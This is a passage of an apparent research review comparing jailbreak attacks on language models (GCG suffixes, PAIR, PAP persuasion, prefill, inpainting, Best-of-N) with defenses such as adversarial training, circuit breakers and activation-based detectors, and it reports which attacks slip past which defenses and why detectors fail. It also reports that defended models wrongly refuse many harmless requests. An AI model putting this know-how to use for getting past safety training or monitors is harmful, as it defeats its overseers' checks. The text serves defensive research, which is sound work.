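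When the test prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. On the attack left out, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral-8B, where the probes did consistently better. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they note that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

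A probe may transfer poorly simply because it predicts success by identifying which attack was used. Success rates vary greatly between attacks, so unless the researchers balanced successes and failures within each attack, this shortcut would raise accuracy on known attacks and be useless on a new one.

Some of the datasets must also have been small. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded on 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300, and the others succeeded on fewer. Attacks on Ministral succeeded much more often, so its probes had more successes to learn from. Kirch and colleagues point out that Ministral had no explicit safety training, but the larger amount of data could explain its probes' better transfer just as well.

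#### Whether the two findings conflict

Both findings can be true. A GCG suffix might lower the refusal signal by drawing attention away from the request, while a role-play prompt might lower it by making the request look like fiction. Restoring the signal would then block both attacks, as in Ball and colleagues' steering experiments. But a probe trained on role-play prompts might learn to recognize convincing fiction, which wouldn't help it predict whether a suffix will work. In this case, the shared component is the drop in the refusal signal, the last step before the answer, and the attack-specific components come earlier.

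The two teams' other experiments also agree more closely than their conclusions do. Ball and colleagues found that the drop in harmfulness doesn't predict an attack's success rate, which is close to what Kirch and colleagues found with probes. Kirch and colleagues also used probes trained on many attacks together to steer models' responses to plain harmful requests. They could make a model more or less compliant, so features learned from jailbreaks also affect its behavior when no jailbreak is present. Nonlinear probes steered models more effectively than linear ones, which suggests that a single direction is at best an approximation.

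If one refusal signal at the end of the prompt determined whether every attack succeeds, a linear probe at that position should detect it and work on new attacks. Kirch and colleagues' main probes averaged the activations over all layers, which may have blurred a signal that is clear only in some layers. Unless that happened, their result counts against the idea that a single shared signal determines whether attacks succeed. It is still compatible with the weaker claim that changing such a signal can block many kinds of attack.

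### What would decide the question

The most useful experiment would run both tests on the same models and prompts, with GCG and PAIR among the attacks. For each attack, researchers would compare successful attempts with failed ones, instead of comparing jailbreaks with plain requests. This would remove the shared baseline from the vectors and stop a probe from relying on the type of attack. If a vector computed this way from GCG both predicted which PAIR attempts succeed and blocked them, that would be strong evidence for a shared mechanism. If it only blocked them, the two attacks would probably share only the final control over refusal.

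Another test would be to restore one signal to its value for the plain request, leave the rest of the jailbreak unchanged, and measure how often the model refuses again. Based on Chua and colleagues' results, restoring the refusal signal should stop DAN, and restoring the harmfulness signal should stop PAIR. Restoring the signal that an attack left intact should have little effect.

Without controls, researchers running a steering experiment can easily mistake damage to the model for a discovery about the attack. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a similar experiment on prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Restoring the harm direction brought back refusals 34 percentage points more often than a random vector of the same size on one model, and 17 points more often on the other. The effect is real, but random vectors accounted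 for a third to a half of the total restoration. Replacing the whole activation restored refusal every time, but so did a control that used activations from harmless prompts, so these refusals came only from disrupting the model. Adding the harm direction during an attack, at four layers and three strengths, never restored refusal selectively.

Experiments that block, copy or weaken attention all show that GCG causally depends on the connection between its suffix and the template tokens, but nobody has yet shown a comparable dependence for PAIR or PAP. The claims that PAIR works by lowering harmfulness and that persuasion leaves it high rest on measurements of successful prompts, and the measured change could be a side effect of whatever makes those prompts work. So it is only a plausible guess that a defense misses semantic attacks because they act on a different signal from GCG.

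These patterns may also vary between models for no reason a defender could see. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models with a billion parameters each. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three runs on each that differed only in random seed. Each pretrained model then had two safety-trained versions, trained on the same examples in different orders. The researchers tested all 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

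Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.78 for models from different runs on different data. Of 91 handwritten attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety training differed, but in 27% when the pretraining seed differed.

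A correlation of 0.81 between runs is still high, but much of it arises because some templates are stronger and some requests are easier to refuse. After Chang and colleagues subtracted these two effects, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Which template works with which request therefore depends heavily on the training run. Most of the studies above examined a single copy of each model, so a pattern such as PAIR lowering harmfulness could be due to that copy as much as to PAIR. Chang and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could measure both directions in each one to see which patterns hold across training runs.

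## Training models against attacks

Adversarial training changes the model itself, unlike filters and rewriters. It generates attacked versions of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them. Training against token-level attacks often gives little protection against semantic attacks, and vice versa.

### The objective

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $\hat y$ a harmful answer and $y_s$ a safe refusal. Let $\mathcal{N}(x)$ be the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attack may use during training. Adversarial training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

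$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y,y_s)}\left[\max_{\hat x \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(\hat x, \hat y, y_s)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the version of the request that does the most damage to the current model. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that version. The two steps alternate, so each new attack targets the updated model. Mazeika and colleagues use the loss

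$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = -\log\left(1 - p_\theta(\hat y \mid \hat x)\right) - \log p_\theta(y_s \mid \hat x)$$

The first term pushes the model away from the harmful answer, and the second pushes it toward the refusal. Another term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. Without it, the easiest solution would be for the model to refuse everything.

The objective gives no guarantee about prompts outside $\mathcal{N}(x)$, and the main methods differ mostly in how they choose this set. Some work instead changes the average over training examples. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the examples on which the attack works best.

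| Method | What the attack may change during training | Set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens of a suffix $s$ | $x$ followed by $s$ |
| CAT | The vectors that represent the tokens | $E(x) + \delta$, with $\delta$ small |
| LAT | Activations at a hidden layer | $f(x) + \delta$ |
| PAP-AT | The wording of the request | Persuasive rewrites $R(x)$ |
| MixAT | The wording, then the vectors | $E(x') + \delta$, with $x'$ in $R(x)$ |

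Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), by Mazeika and colleagues, trains a model on GCG suffixes. Generating one suffix took about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, which made it impractical to start a new search at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 requests with suffixes. At each of 500 training steps, it picks eight requests, improves their suffixes with five GCG iterations against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps, it restarts the suffixes for a fifth of the pool to keep them varied. Using five iterations instead of GCG's usual 500 cuts the computation for each search a hundredfold, but training still took 16 hours on eight processors.

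In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) avoid the search over tokens. A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to each embedding and adjusts it by following the gradient. A typical setup takes ten gradient steps and, after each one, shortens any $\delta_i$ longer than a limit $\varepsilon$. This is fast because vectors, unlike tokens, can change gradually. But the shifted embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens, so CAT trains the model against attacks that no user could type.

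Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the same kind of change deeper in the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into the layers before some point, $f$, and the layers after it, $g$. They then look for a shift $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer $r$ more probable and a harmless answer $c$ less probable:

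$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta)) - \log\left(1 - P(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta))\right)$$

The model then trains on the same expression with $r$ and $c$ swapped.

*MIXAT* adds two methods that change the wording of requests. PAP-AT trains on the persuasive rewrites that PAP produces. MixAT also shifts embeddings, as CAT does for plain requests, starting from a rewrite in about half of the training batches and from the plain request in the rest.

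### Results on Zephyr-7B

The most useful comparison of these methods is *MIXAT*'s test on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model whose developers didn't train it to avoid harmful answers. Without a defense, it complied with 85% of harmful requests even when nobody attacked it. The table gives ASRs in percent. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. These requests can sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The two figures for LAT are for versions that differ in how they preserve the model's ordinary behavior.

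| Method | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 85 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 45 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 50.8 |
| LAT | 45 / 20 | 62.5 / 30 | 85 / 30 | 85 / 27.5 | 37.5 / 2.5 | 80 / 15 | 93.2 / 38.4 |
| PAP-AT | 55 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 94.0 |
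| MixAT | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 56.4 |

A model trained against either token-level or semantic attacks resists that kind, but the other kind can remain about as effective as before. R2D2 and CAT nearly eliminate GCG but leave PAP with success rates of 65% and 40%, respectively. PAP-AT nearly eliminates PAP but leaves GCG at 55%. On larger or better-defended models, PAP-AT helps even less against GCG, which succeeds 52.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 47.5% without the defense, and 67.5% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 70%. The uneven protection therefore isn't simply a result of semantic attacks being harder to stop.

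#### Semantic attacks are not one family

R2D2 shows the most striking contrast between two semantic attacks, with ASRs of 7.5% for PAIR and 65% for PAP, but this contrast is also the least reliable in the table. Mazeika and colleagues tested the same model on 200 requests and found nearly the opposite order, and the MixAT team got a third pattern when they switched to 40 harmful requests from XSTest. The figures below give the ASR for undefended Zephyr first, then for R2D2.

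| Attack | *MIXAT*, HarmBench requests | Mazeika and colleagues | *MIXAT*, XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85 → 0 | 90.5 → 0 | – |
| PAIR | 97.5 → 7.5 | 70 → 57.5 | 90 → 87.5 |
| TAP | 85 → 15 | 83 → 76.5 | 80 → 62.5 |
| PAP | 87.5 → 65 | 31.1 → 20.7 | 60 → 55 |

Part of the difference for PAP probably comes from how successes were counted. Mazeika and colleagues average over all the rewrites of a request, while the much higher undefended rate in *MIXAT* suggests that it counted an attack as successful if any rewrite worked. Counting can't explain the difference for PAIR. R2D2 hardly reduced PAIR's success rate in two of the three tests, so the 7.5% looks like the exception. Mazeika and colleagues note that R2D2 helps less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, and name PAIR and TAP as examples. R2D2's 0% success rate for GCG applies only to short, self-contained requests; when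 the request came with a supporting document, GCG succeeded 21% of the time.

There is better evidence that semantic attacks differ from one another. In Mazeika and colleagues' test, R2D2 cut AutoDAN's success rate from 97.5% to 10.5% and that of handwritten jailbreaks from 83% to 5%, although both attacks use fluent text and R2D2 trains only on gibberish suffixes. CAT also stops these two attacks but lets PAP, TAP and PAIR through more often. When the MixAT team tested CAT on 240 requests, AutoDAN succeeded on 0.8% of them, PAIR on 21%, and PAP and TAP on 38% each.

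The unevenness probably depends on whether the attack keeps the wording of the request. GCG appends text to the request, while AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks insert it into a template, so all three keep the original sentence. PAP, TAP and PAIR reword it. R2D2 and CAT train on requests whose wording stays the same, so the model may learn to refuse whenever a familiar harmful sentence appears, whatever surrounds it. PAP-AT trains on reworded requests and mostly shows the reverse pattern, with GCG and handwritten jailbreaks both succeeding more than 50% of the time. AutoDAN is an exception on Zephyr, where its success rate was 2.5%, but it reached 55% on Qwen2.5-32B. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. One test would be to put PAIR's reworded requests into handwritten templates and see whether CAT still stops them.

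Training against one rewording attack can also leave a model vulnerable to another. On Qwen2.5-32B, PAP-AT, which trains the model on 40 persuasion techniques, cut PAP's success rate from 60% to 35%. It lowered the success rate of PAIR, which searches for new framings, only from 97.5% to 92.5%.

#### How much the individual figures can bear

Each ASR in the Zephyr table comes from 40 requests, so a single request changes it by 2.5 percentage points. The attacks are also random, so results vary between runs. MixAT ran PAIR three times against the same CAT model, and it succeeded on 42.5% (the figure in the table), 17.5% and 5% of requests. Even averaged over three runs, GCG succeeded less often against CAT than the semantic attacks did, at 6% compared with 22% for PAIR, 32% for PAP and 39% for TAP.

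The 0% attack success rates against MixAT are more stable. Over three runs, PAP never succeeded, and TAP and PAIR never exceeded 2.5%. On 240 requests, the three attacks succeeded 2% to 5% of the time. But these results come from a model trained and tested with its parameters rounded to four bits to save memory. Without any rounding, PAP and TAP reached 10%, PAIR reached 12.5% and GCG fell to 5%, so MixAT's main weakness changed from GCG to rewording. MixAT also protected Mistral-7B much less. GCG still succeeded against that model 40% of the time and PAIR 25%.

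### Why MixAT covers more

MixAT's explanation is that embedding shifts around the plain request cover only prompts close to it, while shifts around a rewrite cover a region that neither shifts nor rewrites reach alone. As an illustration, the paper uses a text-embedding model to compare six versions of one harmful request: the plain request, a GCG version and a PAP version, each with and without an embedding shift. The PAP version with a shift was the least similar to the plain request, and was closer overall to the GCG versions.

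This evidence is thin because it comes from a single request. The GCG prompt in the comparison also didn't jailbreak the model, so being close to it may not mean much. Distance from the original isn't always useful either. In another of their examples, shifting a rewrite made the model repeat "the", which gives it no harmful answer to learn to refuse.

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, are much more convincing. One version of MixAT always starts from a rewrite, so it differs from PAP-AT only in adding the embedding shift. Adding the shift reduced the success rate of GCG from 55% to 2.5%, of handwritten jailbreaks from 57.5% to 10%, and of PAIR from 15% to zero. Training on rewrites alone gave little protection against suffix attacks such as GCG, and adding a shift that corresponds to no text provided most of the missing protection.

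A variant called DualAT also trains on rewrites and shifts, but separately, with some batches of unshifted rewrites and some of shifted plain requests. If a variety of attacks were enough on its own, DualAT should do as well as MixAT. The two variants below use rewrites in the same share of batches.

| Share of batches with rewrites | PAIR, MixAT | PAIR, DualAT | GCG, MixAT | GCG, DualAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
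| 10% | 2.5 | 35 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |

With MixAT, PAIR's success rate stays at or below 2.5% even when only a tenth of the batches contain rewrites. DualAT needs rewrites in most batches to reach that level, and by then GCG's success rate is rising again. Combining the two changes in a single example therefore seems to help, at least against PAIR. The GCG figures are too noisy to show much in the middle of the range.

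Adversarial training also works better when the attacks are updated as the model changes. MixAT tested a static version in which all the training attacks were generated against the original model. On Zephyr, PAIR's success rate rose from 0% to 20%, while GCG's stayed about the same. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR's rose from 2.5% to 30% and GCG's from 22.5% to 40%. Attacks that worked on the original model soon stop working on the model in training, which has little more to learn from examples it already refuses.

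Finally, the team replaced a tenth of the training examples with GCG prompts, whose embeddings it also shifted. GCG's success rate fell to 2.5% on Zephyr, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and no semantic attack clearly became more successful. On Zephyr, at least one of the tested attacks still succeeded on 7.5% of requests, compared with 15% for ordinary MixAT and 70% for CAT.

### The cost in refusals and training time

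Most of the robust models refuse many harmless requests. R2D2 answered only a third of the XSTest questions and CAT about half. R2D2 also refused 28 of 40 simple, harmless questions phrased like HarmBench requests, which suggests it partly learned to recognize a style of request. PAP-AT answered 94% of the XSTest questions but gave little protection against GCG. The milder version of LAT answered 93% and failed against nearly every attack. The stronger version answered 38%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 23%, which is no better than guessing among four options.

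The 74% of harmless requests that Zephyr answered after MixAT training depends heavily on chance. Three training runs that differed only in random seed produced models that answered 88%, 74% and 63%. The drop was larger on other models, from 98% to 40% on Llama-3-8B and from 99% to 40% on Qwen2.5-14B. MixAT stores its changes as a small set of added weights, which a developer can scale down to trade some robustness for fewer refusals. On Zephyr, scaling them down to as little as half strength kept most of the robustness.

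Training costs vary by a factor of about 20, mostly depending on whether the method runs GCG. The MixAT paper estimates that training Zephyr costs $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT, $11 with MixAT and $8 with LAT. MixAT is cheaper than CAT partly because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding GCG prompts to MixAT raised its training time on a single processor from about two hours to 16, even with only 100 iterations per suffix.

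### A theory of embedding shifts

CAT succeeds against GCG even though the model never sees a suffix during training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theoretical explanation. Fu and Wang replace the language model with a much simpler one that they can analyze exactly.

In their setting, a prompt is a list of $N$ worked examples $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a new input $x_q$. Each answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in its input, $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and the weights $w$ differ between prompts. The model must infer the pattern from the examples to predict $y_q$. The model is a linear transformer with a single attention layer and none of the usual nonlinear steps. An embedding matrix $W$ converts each input into a vector.

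Training mimics CAT by shifting the embedding of every example by up to $\varepsilon$ in whatever way most increases the prediction error. The test mimics a suffix attack by changing the last $M$ inputs themselves, each by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected error $\mathcal{R}$ under the suffix attack satisfies

$$\mathcal{R} \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

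The singular values $\sigma_i(W)$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A longer or stronger suffix attack raises the bound, while a larger training shift $\varepsilon$ lowers it. If every singular value is 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising $\varepsilon$ to 2 cuts the term to a seventeenth of its original value. Protection against changes to the embeddings can therefore carry over to changes to the inputs.

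#### What the proof assumes

The proof requires normally distributed inputs, a particular starting point for training, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. It also replaces the training loss with a simpler upper bound, because the original loss has no convenient exact solution. These simplifications are common in this kind of theory, but each makes the model less like a chatbot.

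A bigger limitation is that the result is an upper bound, and lowering it doesn't guarantee a lower error. The comparison between values of $\varepsilon$ also treats $W$ as fixed, although $W$ is a product of training. Finally, a model can lower the bound by ignoring its prompt, which would make it perfectly robust but useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, the prediction shrinks toward zero as $\varepsilon$ grows with $W$ fixed. The constant left in the bound comes from the average squared answer, which is, up to a constant factor, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

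The theory also doesn't model semantic attacks. Its attacker changes some of the examples, and the setting has no equivalent of rephrasing a question. At most, the theory explains why CAT works against suffixes.

#### Results on language models

Fu and Wang also trained six language models with CAT and tested them on 100 harmful requests, using four suffix attacks and two prompt-level attacks. The prompt-level attacks were PAIR and DeepInception, which is a handwritten role-play prompt. They sent each attack prompt five times and averaged over the answers. The last column measures answer quality on ordinary instructions as the percentage of comparisons that the model won against an older OpenAI model.

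| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85 → 13 | 64 → 8 | 77 → 37 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 → 7 | 56 → 12 | 91 → 16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41 → 24 | 24 → 13 | 87 → 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 → 3 | 42 → 5 | 86 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 → 21 | 46 → 15 | 91 → 77 |
| Gemma-2B | 42 → 18 | 21 → 4 | 64 → 42 |

CAT shows no consistent gap between token-level and semantic attacks. In Fu and Wang's tests, it cut PAIR's success rate by a larger fraction than GCG's on four of the six models. In *MIXAT*, PAIR still succeeded 70% of the time against Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, slightly more often than against the undefended model. The theory can't explain the good results against PAIR. Fu and Wang's models may have lost so much general ability that they answered fewer prompts of any kind, as Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 kept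 most of its quality and still resisted PAIR fairly well. The two teams also ran PAIR differently, with the MixAT team giving it 20 parallel attempts per request and Fu and Wang allowing ten rounds of refinement.

The bound suggests that an embedding matrix should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on how much the singular values vary:

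$$\beta \sum_i \left(\sigma_i(W) - \bar\sigma(W)\right)^2$$

On Llama-2, ER-CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 24% to 16% and PAIR's from 13% to 5%, with similar answer quality. On Vicuna, it raised the win rate from 37% to 65%, but PAIR's success rate doubled to 16%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT. The lower weight alone could explain the better answers and weaker defense on Vicuna. Changing the size of the penalty, $\beta$, made surprisingly little difference, which suggests that something else contributed to the results.

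Embedding shifts don't help in every setting. *SecPO* (2026) tests them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing. Llama-3.1-8B had ASRs of 2.2% to 7.0% after six ways of training with embedding shifts, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which a team led by Andy Zou introduced in 2024, dispense with the attack during training. The idea is that any successful jailbreak must eventually lead the model to produce harmful content, so training can target the activations that produce it instead of the prompts that lead there. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations $h_{\text{old}}$ with those of the model in training, $h_{\text{new}}$, on the same text. Harmful and harmless texts get different losses:

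$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

The first loss is zero once the new activations are at an angle of 90° or more to the old ones. The later layers then no longer receive the representation they need to continue the harmful answer, and the model often produces nonsense. The second loss keeps everything else unchanged. Since the method doesn't depend on any particular $\mathcal{N}(x)$, it should in principle work equally well on token-level and semantic attacks.

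*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compared it with adversarial training on Llama-3-8B, using 100 harmful requests. The attacks included Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request until one works, and inpainting. Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. The attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful answer, and the model writes prompts that could plausibly have come before it.

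| Method | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 |

Circuit breakers keep the success rates of both GCG and PAIR below 10%, roughly as they did on the same model in Xu and colleagues' tests. But Best-of-N still succeeds on more than half of the requests, and attacks designed against circuit breakers have since succeeded too. The method therefore seems to derail a narrower range of harmful activations than its design suggests.

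Inpainting breaks every earlier defense in the table, including MixAT with GCG. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fail because it misses the worst-case change around a training prompt or because it lacks training prompts like the ones attackers will use. Embedding shifts address the first problem. Forty persuasion techniques cover only a small fraction of the ways to reword a request. Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT's embedding shifts to prompts from the diffusion model.

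DAT cuts inpainting's success rate to 32%, but unlike the other methods, it trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. Against PAIR, which none of them trained on, DAT does slightly worse than MixAT with GCG. DAT needs both the diffusion prompts and the embedding shifts. When a model trained on the diffusion prompts alone, inpainting's success rate was 23%, but GCG's reached 20% and Best-of-N's 88%. More varied prompts also helped. In a separate experiment, training on 16 diffusion prompts per request instead of one lowered inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%.

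## Detectors that read activations, prompts or answers

A detector decides whether to block an exchange, without changing the prompt or the model. It can examine the prompt, the activations the model computes while reading it, or the answer. GCG and PAIR produce very different prompts, but when both succeed, the model writes much the same harmful answer. A detector that reads answers should therefore perform more evenly across attack types than one that reads prompts.

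Most detectors compute a score and block anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

### Prompt classifiers

A prompt classifier is usually a language model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary requests. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that its main weakness is coverage. It works well on attacks similar to its training examples but can miss new ones, and broadening the examples tends to make it refuse more harmless requests. Chu and colleagues' results for Prompt Guard fit this account. It stopped every LAA prompt, all of which use a known template, but few PAIR prompts. But Chen and colleagues found the reverse.

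DoubtProbe is designed not to depend on known attacks. It extracts a structured summary of the request, reconstructs the request from the summary alone, and compares the result with the original. If an attacker has scattered the request through a piece of code, the summary tends to lose parts of it, so the two versions won't match. The reconstruction of a role-play prompt might match the original, so DoubtProbe separately checks the original prompt for harmful intent.

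With Qwen2.5-72B running these checks, the success rate fell from 15.2% to 0.1% for CodeAttack and from 29.3% to 10% on JBB, a more general jailbreak benchmark. The false alarm rate was about 2% on two sets of harmless requests. Comparing a request with its reconstruction doesn't require examples of an attack, but it seems best suited to attacks that rearrange the request. Detecting fluent attacks still depends mostly on the second check, which has to recognize harmful intent in the wording.

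### Latent Guard

A persuasive prompt can lower a model's refusal signal and leave its harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard to use that remaining signal. It stores the average activation at each layer for a set of harmful requests, $\mu_\ell^{+}$, and for a set of harmless ones, $\mu_\ell^{-}$. For a new prompt $x$, it takes the activation $h_\ell(x)$ at the end of the user's instruction and computes

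$$S(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\left[\cos(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{+}) - \cos(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{-})\right]$$

where $\ell = 0$ is the embedding and $L$ is the number of layers. It flags the prompt if the score is at least zero, meaning that the prompt resembles the harmful requests at least as much as the harmless ones. This costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes these activations anyway.

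Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on prompts that had jailbroken the model through suffixes, persuasion or templates. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The results on suffixes and templates were less striking. Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard as competitive with Llama Guard 3 across the attack types and better in some cases, particularly on persuasion.

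The persuasion figures come from a set of only harmful prompts, so they don't measure false alarms. Llama Guard 3 may simply have had a stricter threshold. But Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so it wasn't just flagging everything.

#### A test with equal false alarms

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared detectors across 15 models, using 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones looked more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted how many harmful prompts each detector caught.

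| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the instruction | 23% |
| Latent Guard's formula, moved | Activations just before the answer | 44% |
| Linear probe | Activations at the end of the instruction | 31% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | Text | 24% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | Text | 33% |
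| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 40% |

Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models and significantly more in none. Llama Guard 3 beat it in every model and was also better at ranking harmful persuasion prompts above harmless ones, a comparison that doesn't depend on any threshold. Zhao and colleagues' result of 75% against 17.8% therefore probably depends heavily on the two detectors' thresholds. The choice of prompts and models could also explain part of the difference, since Zhao and colleagues used only prompts that had already worked, and Mishra and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 but not Qwen2.

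Persuasive framing made Latent Guard worse at ranking prompts by harmfulness in all 15 models, and more training data didn't fix this. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class solved the problem, and it ranked the persuasion prompts better than the sentence-embedding classifier in every model. So the activations seem to contain information about harm that remains under persuasive framing, but Latent Guard's comparison of averages doesn't extract it well.

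Moving Latent Guard's formula to the last token before the answer raised its detection rate to 44%, but the score at that position closely tracks whether the model refuses. The detector caught 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and only 18% of those it answered. Many of those answers weren't jailbreaks. In a sample of 135 harmful requests that a phrase-matching rule counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitized or worded as refusals that the rule missed.

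This makes it difficult to detect both kinds of attack. A detector that tracks the refusal decision is likely to fail when a suffix or a persona prompt lowers the refusal signal. At the end of the instruction, the signal depends less on refusal but is more sensitive to rewording. Mishra and colleagues' reworded prompts didn't include GCG suffixes, so their results provide little evidence of how Latent Guard performs on token-level attacks.

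#### Why easy tests mislead

Nearly every detector in Mishra and colleagues' comparison, including the one based on word frequencies, was close to perfect on test prompts that resembled the training data. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports a similar problem with probes. They distinguished harmful from harmless prompts very well even on a model's earliest checkpoints, close to random initialization, before the model could have learned much about harm. This is probably because a few telltale words were enough to separate the two sets. A probe that relies on those words would probably miss a semantic attack that avoids them, even if the probe scored very well on the original test.

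Activation-based defenses can also change how the model processes a prompt, rather than just block it. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) identify the layers whose activations differ most between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, then skip those layers while the model runs. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behavior on 94% of harmless prompts. They expect training on more kinds of attack to improve coverage, so this defense also seems to depend partly on known attacks.

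### JBShield and its two conditions

JBShield looks for signs of both harm and jailbreaking, treating each as a direction in activation space. The "toxic" direction $v_t$ is the main direction in which harmful requests differ from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction $v_j$ is the main direction in which jailbreak prompts differ from plain harmful requests. JBShield reads each at a single layer, at the last token of the prompt.

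To score a new prompt $x$, JBShield measures how far its activation has moved from the relevant average, and whether the movement points along the stored direction:

$$s_t = \cos\left(h(x) - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},\; v_t\right) \qquad s_j = \cos\left(h(x) - \bar h_{\text{harmful}},\; v_j\right)$$

JBShield flags a prompt only if its toxic score $s_t$ and jailbreak score $s_j$ both reach their thresholds, $s_t \ge T_t$ and $s_j \ge T_j$. A plain harmful request should have a high toxic score but a low jailbreak score, so JBShield leaves it for the model to refuse. Another component can steer the activations, strengthening the toxic concept and weakening the jailbreak concept.

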